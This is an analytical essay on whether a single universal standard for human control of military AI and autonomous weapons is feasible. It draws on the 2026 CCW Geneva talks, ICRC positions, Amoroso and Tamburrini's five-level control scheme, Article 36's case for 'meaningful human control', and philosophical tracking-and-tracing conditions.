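# Can there be one standard for human control of military AI?

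## What human control means and what a universal standard would be

Human control of military AI means the role people keep in decisions about force when armed forces use software to find, choose or attack targets. Governments have debated it mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2017. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 states parties agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires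 human control and judgement. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the conference did not decide whether their work will end in a binding instrument.

Agreeing that humans must keep control does not settle what any particular human has to do. For example, it leaves open what the human must do when a warship's gun shoots down an incoming missile, when a drone searches a stretch of front for tanks and dives on one after its sensors find a match, or when a program at a headquarters sifts surveillance data and produces a list of people to strike.

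A sailor may have only seconds with the gun, and can do little more than switch it on, watch it and switch it off. Somebody can choose the drone's area, flying time and target vehicle type, but can call it back only if the radio link works, and the enemy is probably jamming it. There may be time to check every name on the list, though nothing guarantees that anyone will. A rule that "a human must approve each strike" would be easy to satisfy on paper for the list and difficult to satisfy for the drone, and it could defeat the purpose of the gun.

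### Weapons that select targets and programs that recommend them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or sound, and the weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the set of characteristics it treats as a target. A match triggers the strike, so the user does not know in advance which object will set the weapon off, or exactly when and where.

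A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, along with certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and dive on a target) and the rapid-fire guns that ships use against missiles. It does not count weapons that merely navigate by themselves or stay locked on a target that a person picked, or drones whose remote operators make every targeting decision.

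Autonomous weapons need a careful definition because people always play some part in their use. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft for the Geneva talks, a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. On the last day of the 2026 talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew a finer distinction, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software. He said that attackers choose the target themselves when they have identified a particular formation, but not when they specify a class of objects and the system determines which to attack. So a drone that a crew sends after "tanks" is an autonomous weapon, but the same drone may not be one if the crew sends it after a particular column they have already found.

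*Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign organisation Article 36, supported wording that would have covered weapons needing only nominal human input after activation. Without such wording, a state could add a confirmation step that nobody has the time or information to refuse, and call the weapon human-operated.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. The program with the list is one such system. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI discusses these systems alongside autonomous weapons, and humanitarian law covers attacks that rely on either. But the Geneva definition covers only weapons that engage targets themselves, and the ICRC's legal paper does not cover decision-support tools. A standard for autonomous weapons could be very strict and still not apply to the program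 with the list, even if the officer approving the names does little more than click through them.

### Three jobs for a person

A person usually controls the use of such systems in one of three roles: approving each attack before it happens, supervising with a veto while the weapon operates, or setting limits before launch on what it may attack, where and for how long. Soldiers and engineers often call the first role being "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". The roles can be combined. For example, a ship's captain can restrict a gun to one sector of the sky while an operator watches the screen, ready to stop it. The ICRC finds that operators now supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines as the exception.

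Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators may have the least control of anyone involved, because they get tired, cannot keep pace with machines, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It argues that a commander who confines the weapon in advance to a defined area, category of target and period of time can do more than an operator who intervenes at the last minute. The essay also counts engineers' choices about the training data and the design of the operator's screen as human control.

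Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input during earlier phases cannot substitute for control by the user at the point of use, including during a specific attack. That seems right for engineers, since someone who selected images of tanks two years ago knows nothing about the village where the drone is now flying. It applies less to the commander, who sets limits for the specific attack and location using current information.

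### What the law requires of people

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that matter here. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attackers should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to take feasible care, before and during the attack, to verify the target and spare civilians.

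These rules bind people. States and armed groups are abstractions, as the ICRC points out, so the law works only through what people decide and do. Some provisions refer to those people directly, such as the article on precautions in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The 2025 Geneva draft likewise places the obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and "not on machines".

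The rules also call for judgements about circumstances that are hard to capture in a target profile. The ICRC gives several examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money remains protected from attack, but one who does it to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. The two may look identical to a camera. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender moves much like a soldier about to shoulder one. A civilian vehicle that the army has borrowed to carry troops is a military target only while it is used that way. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because it compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

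Russia claimed that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have big advantages and can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Russia may be right. A sensor that recognised a tank more reliably than a frightened gunner would improve distinction, the separation of military targets from civilians. But it could not judge whether destroying a tank next to a clinic justified the harm to civilians, or be held responsible for the decision.

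The three rules do not specify when the legal judgement must be made. If the weapon selects its targets after activation, the ICRC reasons, the judgement has to come before activation and cover every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its use. The ICRC thinks users can meet this demand only under strict limits. It also acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins. But it reads the law as allowing one advance judgement to cover many possible strikes, provided that the person making it can foresee them. Opponents of a treaty rely on the same body of law. A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, listed Russia and the United States among the states that consider existing law sufficient.

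### Steering a weapon and limiting what it does

"Human control" can refer to two different abilities. Control over the system is the ability to direct, stop or override the weapon while it operates. Control over effects is the ability to anticipate and limit what an attack will do, whether or not anyone steers the weapon.

A person can have control over effects without control over the system. The ICRC mentions a weapon that reacts to the signature (sound, shape and direction of travel) of one type of enemy military submarine, and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. Suppose a navy places such a weapon in waters where it has good reason to expect enemy submarines of that type and no others, and sets it to disable itself after two days. Once the weapon is in place, no signal reaches it, so the commander cannot redirect, pause or recall it. The commander still knows fairly well what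 it may hit, where, and until when.

An operator with a live video feed and a working stop button might supervise a weapon that attacks utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers. The ICRC warns that fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. If the operator has four seconds per truck and a grainy picture, the operator can stop the weapon but has very little control over who dies. Just Security calls intervention under such conditions "more symbolic than substantive".

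The December 2025 Geneva draft puts more weight on effects. It prohibits the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It is less strict about stopping the weapon. States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in a mechanism for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The submarine weapon could meet that requirement. The ICRC wants more, including effective supervision and timely intervention, but it also accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

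Control over effects is still demanding, because the user must understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour. The ICRC thinks using a weapon that can't be understood this well amounts to firing blind, and it would ban such weapons, including those whose behaviour machine learning changes after activation.

### Three things a universal standard could be

A universal standard is a rule on human control meant to bind every state and cover every military AI system. People use the term for at least three different rules.

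A universal standard could be the general principle that humans remain in control, which few openly oppose. At the September 2026 meeting, Russia described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but said that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both accept the principle but disagree about whether each state should decide for itself what it requires.

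A universal standard can be a fixed procedure, the same step for every weapon. The obvious candidate is that a human approves every strike. Chengke Liu and Wei Xu, two researchers in China, come close to this in their general survey, *Human-controllable AI* (2025). They hold that in high-risk operations, including the deployment of autonomous weapons, AI must serve only as a support tool and humans must make the final decision. This would rule out the automatic mode of the ship's gun if a human has to approve each target, but it would rule out hardly anything if a human only has to decide whether to deploy the gun.

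A universal standard can also be a shared minimum, a set of requirements that every system and use must meet, with further measures varying by context. The December 2025 draft roughly follows this approach. It calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, then lists measures such as a responsible chain of command, limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters. A navy might satisfy most of these requirements for its gun with a supervising operator and a narrow sector of fire, while a drone unit would have to rely on limits on time and area.

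A minimum standard can be strict without prescribing a procedure. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft elements as a baseline and add two rules. One would ban LAWS that are triggered by the presence of people or that have people as their target profile. The other would allow LAWS to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, which would exclude a bus that carries troops one day and schoolchildren the next. Both rules would apply to all states and all LAWS, and neither would require anyone to approve individual strikes.

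So a person can accept the principle and reject the procedure without contradiction. Türkiye took this position on 4 September 2026, according to that day's United Nations transcript. It was ready to join the consensus on a text that refers throughout to control and human judgement, but it stated for the record that nobody should read those references as "requiring constant direct human control" of a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty, but this part of its position is coherent even if one disagrees with the rest. A captain who switches on the gun in that sea, against that kind of object, has made a decision and can answer for it, even though no human approved the particular burst that hit the missile.

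Much of the disagreement over "one standard" arises because people shift between these meanings. The objection that no single rule could suit both a sea mine and a missile defence battery is strong against a fixed procedure, needs much more argument against a shared minimum, and has no force against the bare principle. Advocates of regulation make the opposite mistake when they treat near-universal agreement that "humans must stay in control" as support for a particular safeguard. Liu and Xu also shift between meanings within their chapter, saying elsewhere in it that human control does not require direct and constant operational control.

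Better definitions won't settle every disagreement, though. Russia and Austria probably understand each other well, but they disagree about whether other states should have a say in how a government controls its own weapons.

The lack of a shared term makes human control harder to define. Campaigners use "meaningful human control," which Liu and Xu trace to a 2013 report by Article 36. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), treats such control as a condition of responsibility and accountability. United States policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment," which fixes no single level. The Geneva drafts up to 2026 use "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which makes the form of control depend on the circumstances.

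Vague wording can help diplomacy. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a network of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, say the campaigners' phrase had a "constructive ambiguity" that made dialogue easier. The Geneva phrase is also somewhat ambiguous. The chair asked delegations whether adopting it meant accepting that, in some situations, people may exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary, and when. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, records both questions.

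## The argument that one rule cannot fit every system

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* addressed which features of the context should settle how much control a weapon needs, years before the Geneva chair asked that question. They thought that states, scholars and campaigners were wrong to look for a single formula. In their view, the control needed to serve its purposes differs between weapons, so any formula for all of them will be too strict for some or too lax for others. They still want a strict rule for all weapons, which states may relax only together, one kind of weapon at a time, rather than each deciding for itself.

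### What human control is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini work out the purposes of human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. If an objection is sound, human control has to prevent whatever the objection is about.

One objection is that the weapons will break humanitarian law because they can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones as well as a competent and conscientious soldier can. Machine-learning systems are a particular worry because researchers have deliberately tricked them into bizarre errors that a person would notice at once. So a human has to act as a fail-safe to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.

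Another objection is that nobody may be guilty when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. A criminal court needs proof that somebody acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander can say that the weapon behaved unpredictably, the programmer can say that she never chose the target, and the official who reviewed the weapon can say that he played only a small part. All of them may be right, so human control has to ensure that somebody can be held responsible for the attack.

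The last objection is about dignity. A person facing a machine cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side, and Amoroso and Tamburrini extend this to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. They infer that a moral agent, meaning a human being, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This is the weakest of the three objections, at least for readers who don't already find it convincing, because a soldier killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away could not appeal to anyone either. Rejecting it still leaves the objections about the fail-safe and blame.

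The human control needed for these purposes depends on the weapon. When a ship's gun fires at a missile, no person's dignity is at stake, and the captain who switched on the gun is easy to identify. The human is mostly needed as a fail-safe, in case the gun mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat. A drone that hunts for tanks near a village raises all three problems of dignity, responsibility and mistaken targets.

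Amoroso and Tamburrini sort the relevant differences into what a weapon does, where it does it and how. "What" covers whether the mission is defensive, whether planners chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets contain people. "Where" covers how fast the surroundings change and whether civilians, friendly troops or enemy robots are nearby. "How" covers abilities that make the weapon harder to predict, such as learning, swarming or loitering.

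### Too lax for the drone, too strict for the gun

Those who make this argument cite the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach as an example of a formula that is too lax. Under it, commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. That may be enough for a bunker that planners have found and mapped, but it helps little with a target that appears later, such as a vehicle that drives into the drone's area an hour after launch. The state still owes civilians there a duty of care, but none of its people can influence what happens once the drone is launched.

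Other proposals require the same close human control for every weapon and every use. Amoroso and Tamburrini praise the humanitarian motive behind them but warn that such rules might ban the American Phalanx (a rapid-fire gun that protects ships), Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. All three shoot down incoming projectiles, and nobody had disputed their legality.

Strictly speaking, two bad formulas don't prove that every formula is bad. To get that far, the argument needs a list of all the ways in which a person and a weapon can divide the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini have one, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

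| Level | The program | The person | When the scheme permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Leaves the choice of target to the person | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Always |
| L3 | Selects targets | Approves each before the attack | By exception, for targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
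| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | By exception, for purely defensive systems |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets on goals set beforehand | Does nothing further after activation | Almost never |

A rule that picks L1, L2 or L3 from this list requires a human decision before each attack, which is too slow for the gun. A rule that picks L4 or L5 lets the drone attack without approval, with at best a supervisor who might react in time. The argument therefore defeats any universal rule that picks a level, but it doesn't show that a universal rule has to pick one.

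### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 for every weapon unless states have agreed otherwise. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule, under which a specified lower level of human control is enough if a weapon does a certain kind of job in a certain kind of place. For example, a supervisor with a veto would be enough for a system that only protects an inhabited site or vehicle from incoming rockets. They want states to write these rules for specific types and models of weapon, and they consider loitering, learning and swarming strong reasons to keep the higher levels.

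The CCW already contains rules of this kind. Its protocol on incendiary weapons forbids attackers to drop them from the air on a military target within a concentration of civilians. That rule depends on where the target is and applies however accurate the bomb is.

The levels record who takes the final step in a decision, but not how much thought went into it. An officer who picks names from the suggestions of the program that lists people to strike is at L2, within the default, even if he picks one every few seconds. If he only approves names the program has already selected, he is at L3, but in a busy headquarters there may be little difference between choosing and approving.

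Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with this by adding quality requirements. Armed forces must train people in the limits of their weapons and against automation bias. Designers must present data in a form operators can understand, and the system must be able to explain a proposed or imminent action. Weapons that fail these tests are incompatible with meaningful control. This condition is very demanding, perhaps more so than the default itself, since they concede that the deep neural networks of 2019 mostly could not meet it.

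In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini soften the condition for defences that must respond in a split second. They suggest a special regime, perhaps with a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles, and they admit that some defensive functions may be "beyond the limits of human-following". This is awkward for their argument because missile defence, their best example of a weapon that needs only supervision, is also the case in which a supervisor can do least.

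### The Phalanx, the Harpy and the Brimstone

The Phalanx fits the exception for defensive systems because it protects a crewed ship, usually targets missiles, and doesn't travel in search of them. The scheme would therefore let it fire without approval while an operator watches and can stop it.

The Harpy NG is an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on them. Its mission is offensive, it attacks whatever radars are transmitting, and a radar that was in an empty field at launch may have moved next to a clinic an hour later. No exception applies, so a person would have to choose each target, but armies buy such a weapon largely because it can attack without someone doing that. The owner would need to add a reliable video link or give up the autonomous mode, and a reliable link may not be possible against an enemy that jams radio signals.

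The British Brimstone missile falls between the two. It can search for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator has drawn, but it can't loiter, so an operator who fires it without good reason to expect targets there will waste it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case but decide against an exception, because the missile still chooses the targets. Like the Geneva chair in 2026, they treat an order to destroy one particular line of tanks differently. They classify it as L1, even if the missiles in a salvo divide the tanks among themselves.

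An earlier Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini also take this as evidence that even the owners of such weapons have doubts about offensive autonomy. But the modified missile has both modes, so the air force seems to have thought autonomous search was wrong for Afghanistan but not everywhere. That supports the claim that control depends on context more than it supports a default that forbids the mode until other states agree.

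### Catapults, fighter pilots and accepted weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) had already argued in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that any definition of control must fit the ways people control weapons now. They mainly criticized a standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network for which Amoroso and Tamburrini later wrote, had proposed in 2014. The standard required commanders to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

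Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have attacked without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody has ever been able to call back a rock after throwing it. If control under this definition has hardly ever existed in war, it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

One argument against a single rule is that human control varies greatly between kinds of combat. A soldier who bursts into a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter, though senior officers had time to think about the mission. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows only what sensors and computers show, and a computer then guides the missile. A bomber pilot may attack a building that lawyers, staff officers and commanders selected without the pilot's involvement. At least 30 countries have defensive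 systems that fire without a human decision on each target.

Horowitz and Scharre think humans are in control in all of these cases. They contrast these cases with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If the button fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. Unlike the pilot, that person doesn't have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

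Horowitz and Scharre propose three components of meaningful control for every weapon, from the rifle to the missile battery. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, make effective control possible. Their argument is one of the best-known criticisms of a rigid standard, but it ends by proposing a universal standard in which how much information is enough varies with the case.

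The rock example is less convincing than it looks because a rock lands within seconds, at or near its target, while a loitering drone may spend hours over an area before it finds something to attack. In that time, a school bus can arrive or a unit can surrender. Being unable to call a weapon back therefore matters more the longer it continues to select targets. Article 36 makes roughly this distinction in a background paper for the April 2016 Geneva meeting, where it says that a system that operates for longer may need some capacity for timely intervention.

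The argument may also be circular. If a definition must permit the weapons that people already accept, it can never show that they were wrong to accept one. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, and a definition drafted in 1960 to fit accepted weapons would have had to permit those mines.

Horowitz and Scharre give two reasons for their test, and only the first is open to the charge that it assumes every existing weapon is acceptable. The first is that a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons is unlikely to be adopted. This is probably true, but it is a prediction about diplomacy and doesn't establish which weapons are acceptable. The second is that a definition of control should help us see what autonomy changes, which assumes only that control has sometimes existed.

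Amoroso and Tamburrini have a better defence, because they can set acceptance aside and ask whether the Phalanx fulfils the three purposes of control. They can argue that it needs only light supervision because it shoots at missiles. But the fail-safe is again a problem. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, as Horowitz and Scharre themselves mention, and a supervisor who can't follow an engagement won't reliably prevent that. Most people would still want to allow such defences, but the reason has to include the lives of the crews they protect. Those lives are reasonable to weigh, though protecting them isn't one of the purposes on the list. This reason also covers only a particular use, since the argument for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water doesn't carry over to the same gun above a crowded port.

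### Why campaigners wanted a general word

Article 36 begins with two claims that it expects almost everyone to accept. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer told him to, without understanding what he is doing, does not provide that control. It follows that some human control is necessary and must be substantial. Article 36 uses the word "meaningful" for this threshold.

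The paper argues for "meaningful" over other adjectives, partly because it is general, while "appropriate" is specific to the context. It also argues that "effective" and "sufficient" describe outcomes, while "meaningful" expresses a principle and suggests something human rather than administrative or technical.

The wording matters because, if the standard is "appropriate" control, a commander who exercised almost none can answer that the circumstances called for almost none. That answer is harder to give when the standard applies before anyone has looked at the circumstances. A general word at least allows an outsider to say that a use of force had too little control, whatever the circumstances.

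The legal argument for a general rule is stronger than the linguistic one. Humanitarian law requires people to make judgements about each "attack", and Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. It worries that autonomy will broaden what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends weapons to search a whole province for a week and calls it one attack. She might judge the operation lawful on its expected overall results, even though many of its strikes would be unlawful if judged separately. The rule would then fail to protect people, although no soldier had obviously broken it.

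Article 36 doubts that national reviews of new weapons are enough, because reviewers test a weapon against the law's idea of an attack, and widespread use of the weapon may be loosening that idea. A requirement of meaningful control over individual attacks, binding on everyone, is meant to prevent that.

None of this commits Article 36 to a uniform procedure. Its paper lists elements of control, such as predictable technology, accurate information, timely human judgement and a framework of accountability, but accepts that land, sea and air differ. A commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a much smaller piece of land. Article 36 still holds that, in any two equally complex environments, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is under less control. It admits that neither existing law nor its own list determines how much control is enough. For example, sending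 a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles seems reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows, and less so as the group spreads out, but nobody can say exactly where it becomes unreasonable.

Over time the campaigners have cared less about which adjective describes human control. Reaching Critical Will reports that Article 36 later described both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, whichever term is used.

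### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what every case of meaningful control has in common. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful phobia doesn't meet the first condition, because good reasons make no difference to what he does. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process that led to her action isn't really her own. The paper applies both conditions to the whole arrangement of people and machines that carries out an attack.

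Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. For example, an armed force may use some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks their presence if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. A single correct report is not enough, because the method's answer must change when the facts change.

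A system can give the right answers without tracking what it should. Developers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it did so very well, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A target-recognition program might similarly learn to identify enemy tanks by the weather in its training photographs, and nobody would notice until the weather changed.

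The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. A drunk driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who knew what she was releasing may be responsible for a strike she could not have stopped.

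The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of poor training. Many people are involved, and every decision could be traced to someone who approved it, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control.

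These conditions are meant to hold for any autonomous system, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also apply them to self-driving cars. They are less strict than Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme because they don't require anyone to approve or supervise an attack while it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think existing robots could not meet the conditions in the disorder of a modern battlefield, but they leave open that a highly autonomous weapon might one day do so, in suitable operations and with suitable institutions. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 almost entirely. A universal standard can therefore be more permissive than one that varies with the weapon.

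The conditions also require different things in different contexts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful control "context- and norm-dependent", because someone must decide whose reasons count, which ones, and how reliably the system must respond to them. A treaty containing only the two conditions would leave most of the argument unresolved.

It would also leave civilians exposed. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon still meets both conditions. It responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and the result can be traced back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since their conditions are necessary for control but don't guarantee good conduct. Civilians would still need the protection of the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

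### Whether the argument touches a shared minimum

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme contains many universal rules. Its three purposes, its default, and its requirements for training and design apply to every weapon. Their proposed treaty would require, in a general provision, that all weapon systems be under meaningful human control, and would then set out the details. It is therefore a mistake to cite them against universal standards as such.

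Still, their dilemma returns if the shared minimum is a level of human control. Requiring every weapon to have at least a supervisor with a veto would outlaw the anti-submarine weapon that no signal can reach, however carefully the navy chose its target profile and waters. Setting the minimum at L5 would rule out no weapons.

A minimum standard made up of conditions avoids this problem. Suppose someone who understands the weapon must decide to use it in that particular place, be able to foresee what it may hit, and answer for the result. The navy may be able to meet these conditions for its anti-submarine weapon, but a drone crew with a week's training and software that changed last night may not, even with a live video feed. Humanitarian law's rule of proportionality already works this way. It applies to every attacker and every weapon, but what counts as "excessive" depends on the attack.

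One objection is that such conditions are too vague to enforce. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compared definitions by states and civil society and found recurring elements, including predictability, an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, supervision and accountability. It also found that words like "predictability" have no settled meaning, and that the main parties disagreed over whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation. It concluded that the concept of meaningful human control was not yet definite enough to regulate with. Vagueness alone doesn't seem to justify that conclusion, since lawyers manage with "feasible" precautions, which are no more definite. The dispute over cancelling is more serious, because the parties disagree on a yes-or-no question that better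 drafting won't settle.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) extends the case for variety to definitions, arguing that no single definition will be correct for every purpose and that specific rules need interchangeable definitions refined for specific uses. This approach suits a manual on naval guns, but a treaty needs one common description of what it covers, or states will disagree about which weapons have to meet the minimum. The ICRC (2026) therefore treats the draft's description of LAWS as the foundation for everything after it, and has warned states against narrowing it.

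A more radical objection is that the general principle is itself a mistake. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes speaking of human command instead of control, and argues that it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy a requirement of control. There is little paradox in this, because people routinely limit useful machines, and a weapon allowed to search only one valley is still useful. Changing the word wouldn't help either, because we would still have to ask how much a commander must know, and about which attacks, for the command to be meaningful.

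### Who grants the exceptions

The United States also says that one size doesn't fit all, and Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2018 American statement of this view with apparent approval. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, reports that American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

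Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, a new weapon that no exception covers has to operate at L1 or L2 until states agree on something else, while under the American approach its owner decides what level of judgement is appropriate. Both sides accept that weapons vary, so that fact can't settle which approach is better. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof when there is no specific rule, and critics of the American approach add that it would let states judge themselves.

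The strict default is attractive because it makes it harder for a state to exempt a weapon merely by declaring it safe, but it doesn't rule this out. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have states agree on the exceptions together, but they suggest that each state then notify the others which of its weapons it places under an exception, and why. Each state would therefore still classify its own weapons. A state might claim, and its drone crew might believe, that an armed drone circling a forward base has an exclusively defensive function.

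Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for catching abuses, under which states would keep records of each engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation when there is evidence of illegal autonomous operation. Such records could show that a defensive system had been used to seek out targets, but not whether states had set the right limits on the exception.

The CCW decides by consensus. If the scheme became a protocol to that treaty and its exceptions also required consensus, one state could block any of them. Until every member agreed to an exception, the default would forbid members to use the Phalanx in its automatic mode. No state whose navy relies on it would join on those terms. In practice, negotiators would have to settle the exceptions for existing weapons before anyone signed, so the rules would depend heavily on the weapons states already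 have.

Later weapons would be harder to approve, because a navy that wanted an automatic defence against a new kind of drone might need the consent of the state that builds the drone. A treaty outside the CCW could let its members decide by majority. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that concerned states may negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. But the states with the most autonomous weapons could stay out of such a treaty.

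## Limits on targets, time and area as forms of control

A commander who can't steer a weapon can still decide what it may attack, in which area, for how long and how many times. She can also clear civilians out of its way, keep a way to stop it, or set it to shut itself down. These measures help her foresee what the weapon will hit, but none is reliable alone, so armed forces usually combine several.

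*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the measures into three groups. The first limits the weapon's targets, area, duration and explosive effect, and sets the conditions under which it must stop. The second controls the environment, mostly by keeping civilians out. The third covers human-machine interaction, meaning supervision and the ability to intervene. Together, the measures should give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and enough influence over it that the attack still reflects a human judgement.

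The grouping came out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Some experts there thought that users would need to control less during an attack as weapons became more sophisticated. Others thought that humanitarian law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as the minimum that users should exercise, which probably helps explain why the list has lasted. The participants also worked through hypothetical missions on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination of measures was likely to suit them all.

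The ICRC (2022) turned the grouping into recommended rules. These would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, and would require effective supervision. Many of these measures reappear in the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, but states disagree about how far they should be mandatory.

### What the weapon treats as a target

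A 2019 Article 36 discussion paper by Richard Moyes distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner who fires a shell does the first, since the shell hits whatever is at the chosen place and moment. With an autonomous weapon, the person launching it chooses a kind of thing to hit, and the place and moment depend on where the sensors find a match. Engineers encode this "what" in the target profile, for example as a weight or a radar signature.

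A profile never matches the intended targets exactly. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kg, so its profile includes children and goats as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg, so almost nobody on foot would set it off, but a farmer on a tractor would.

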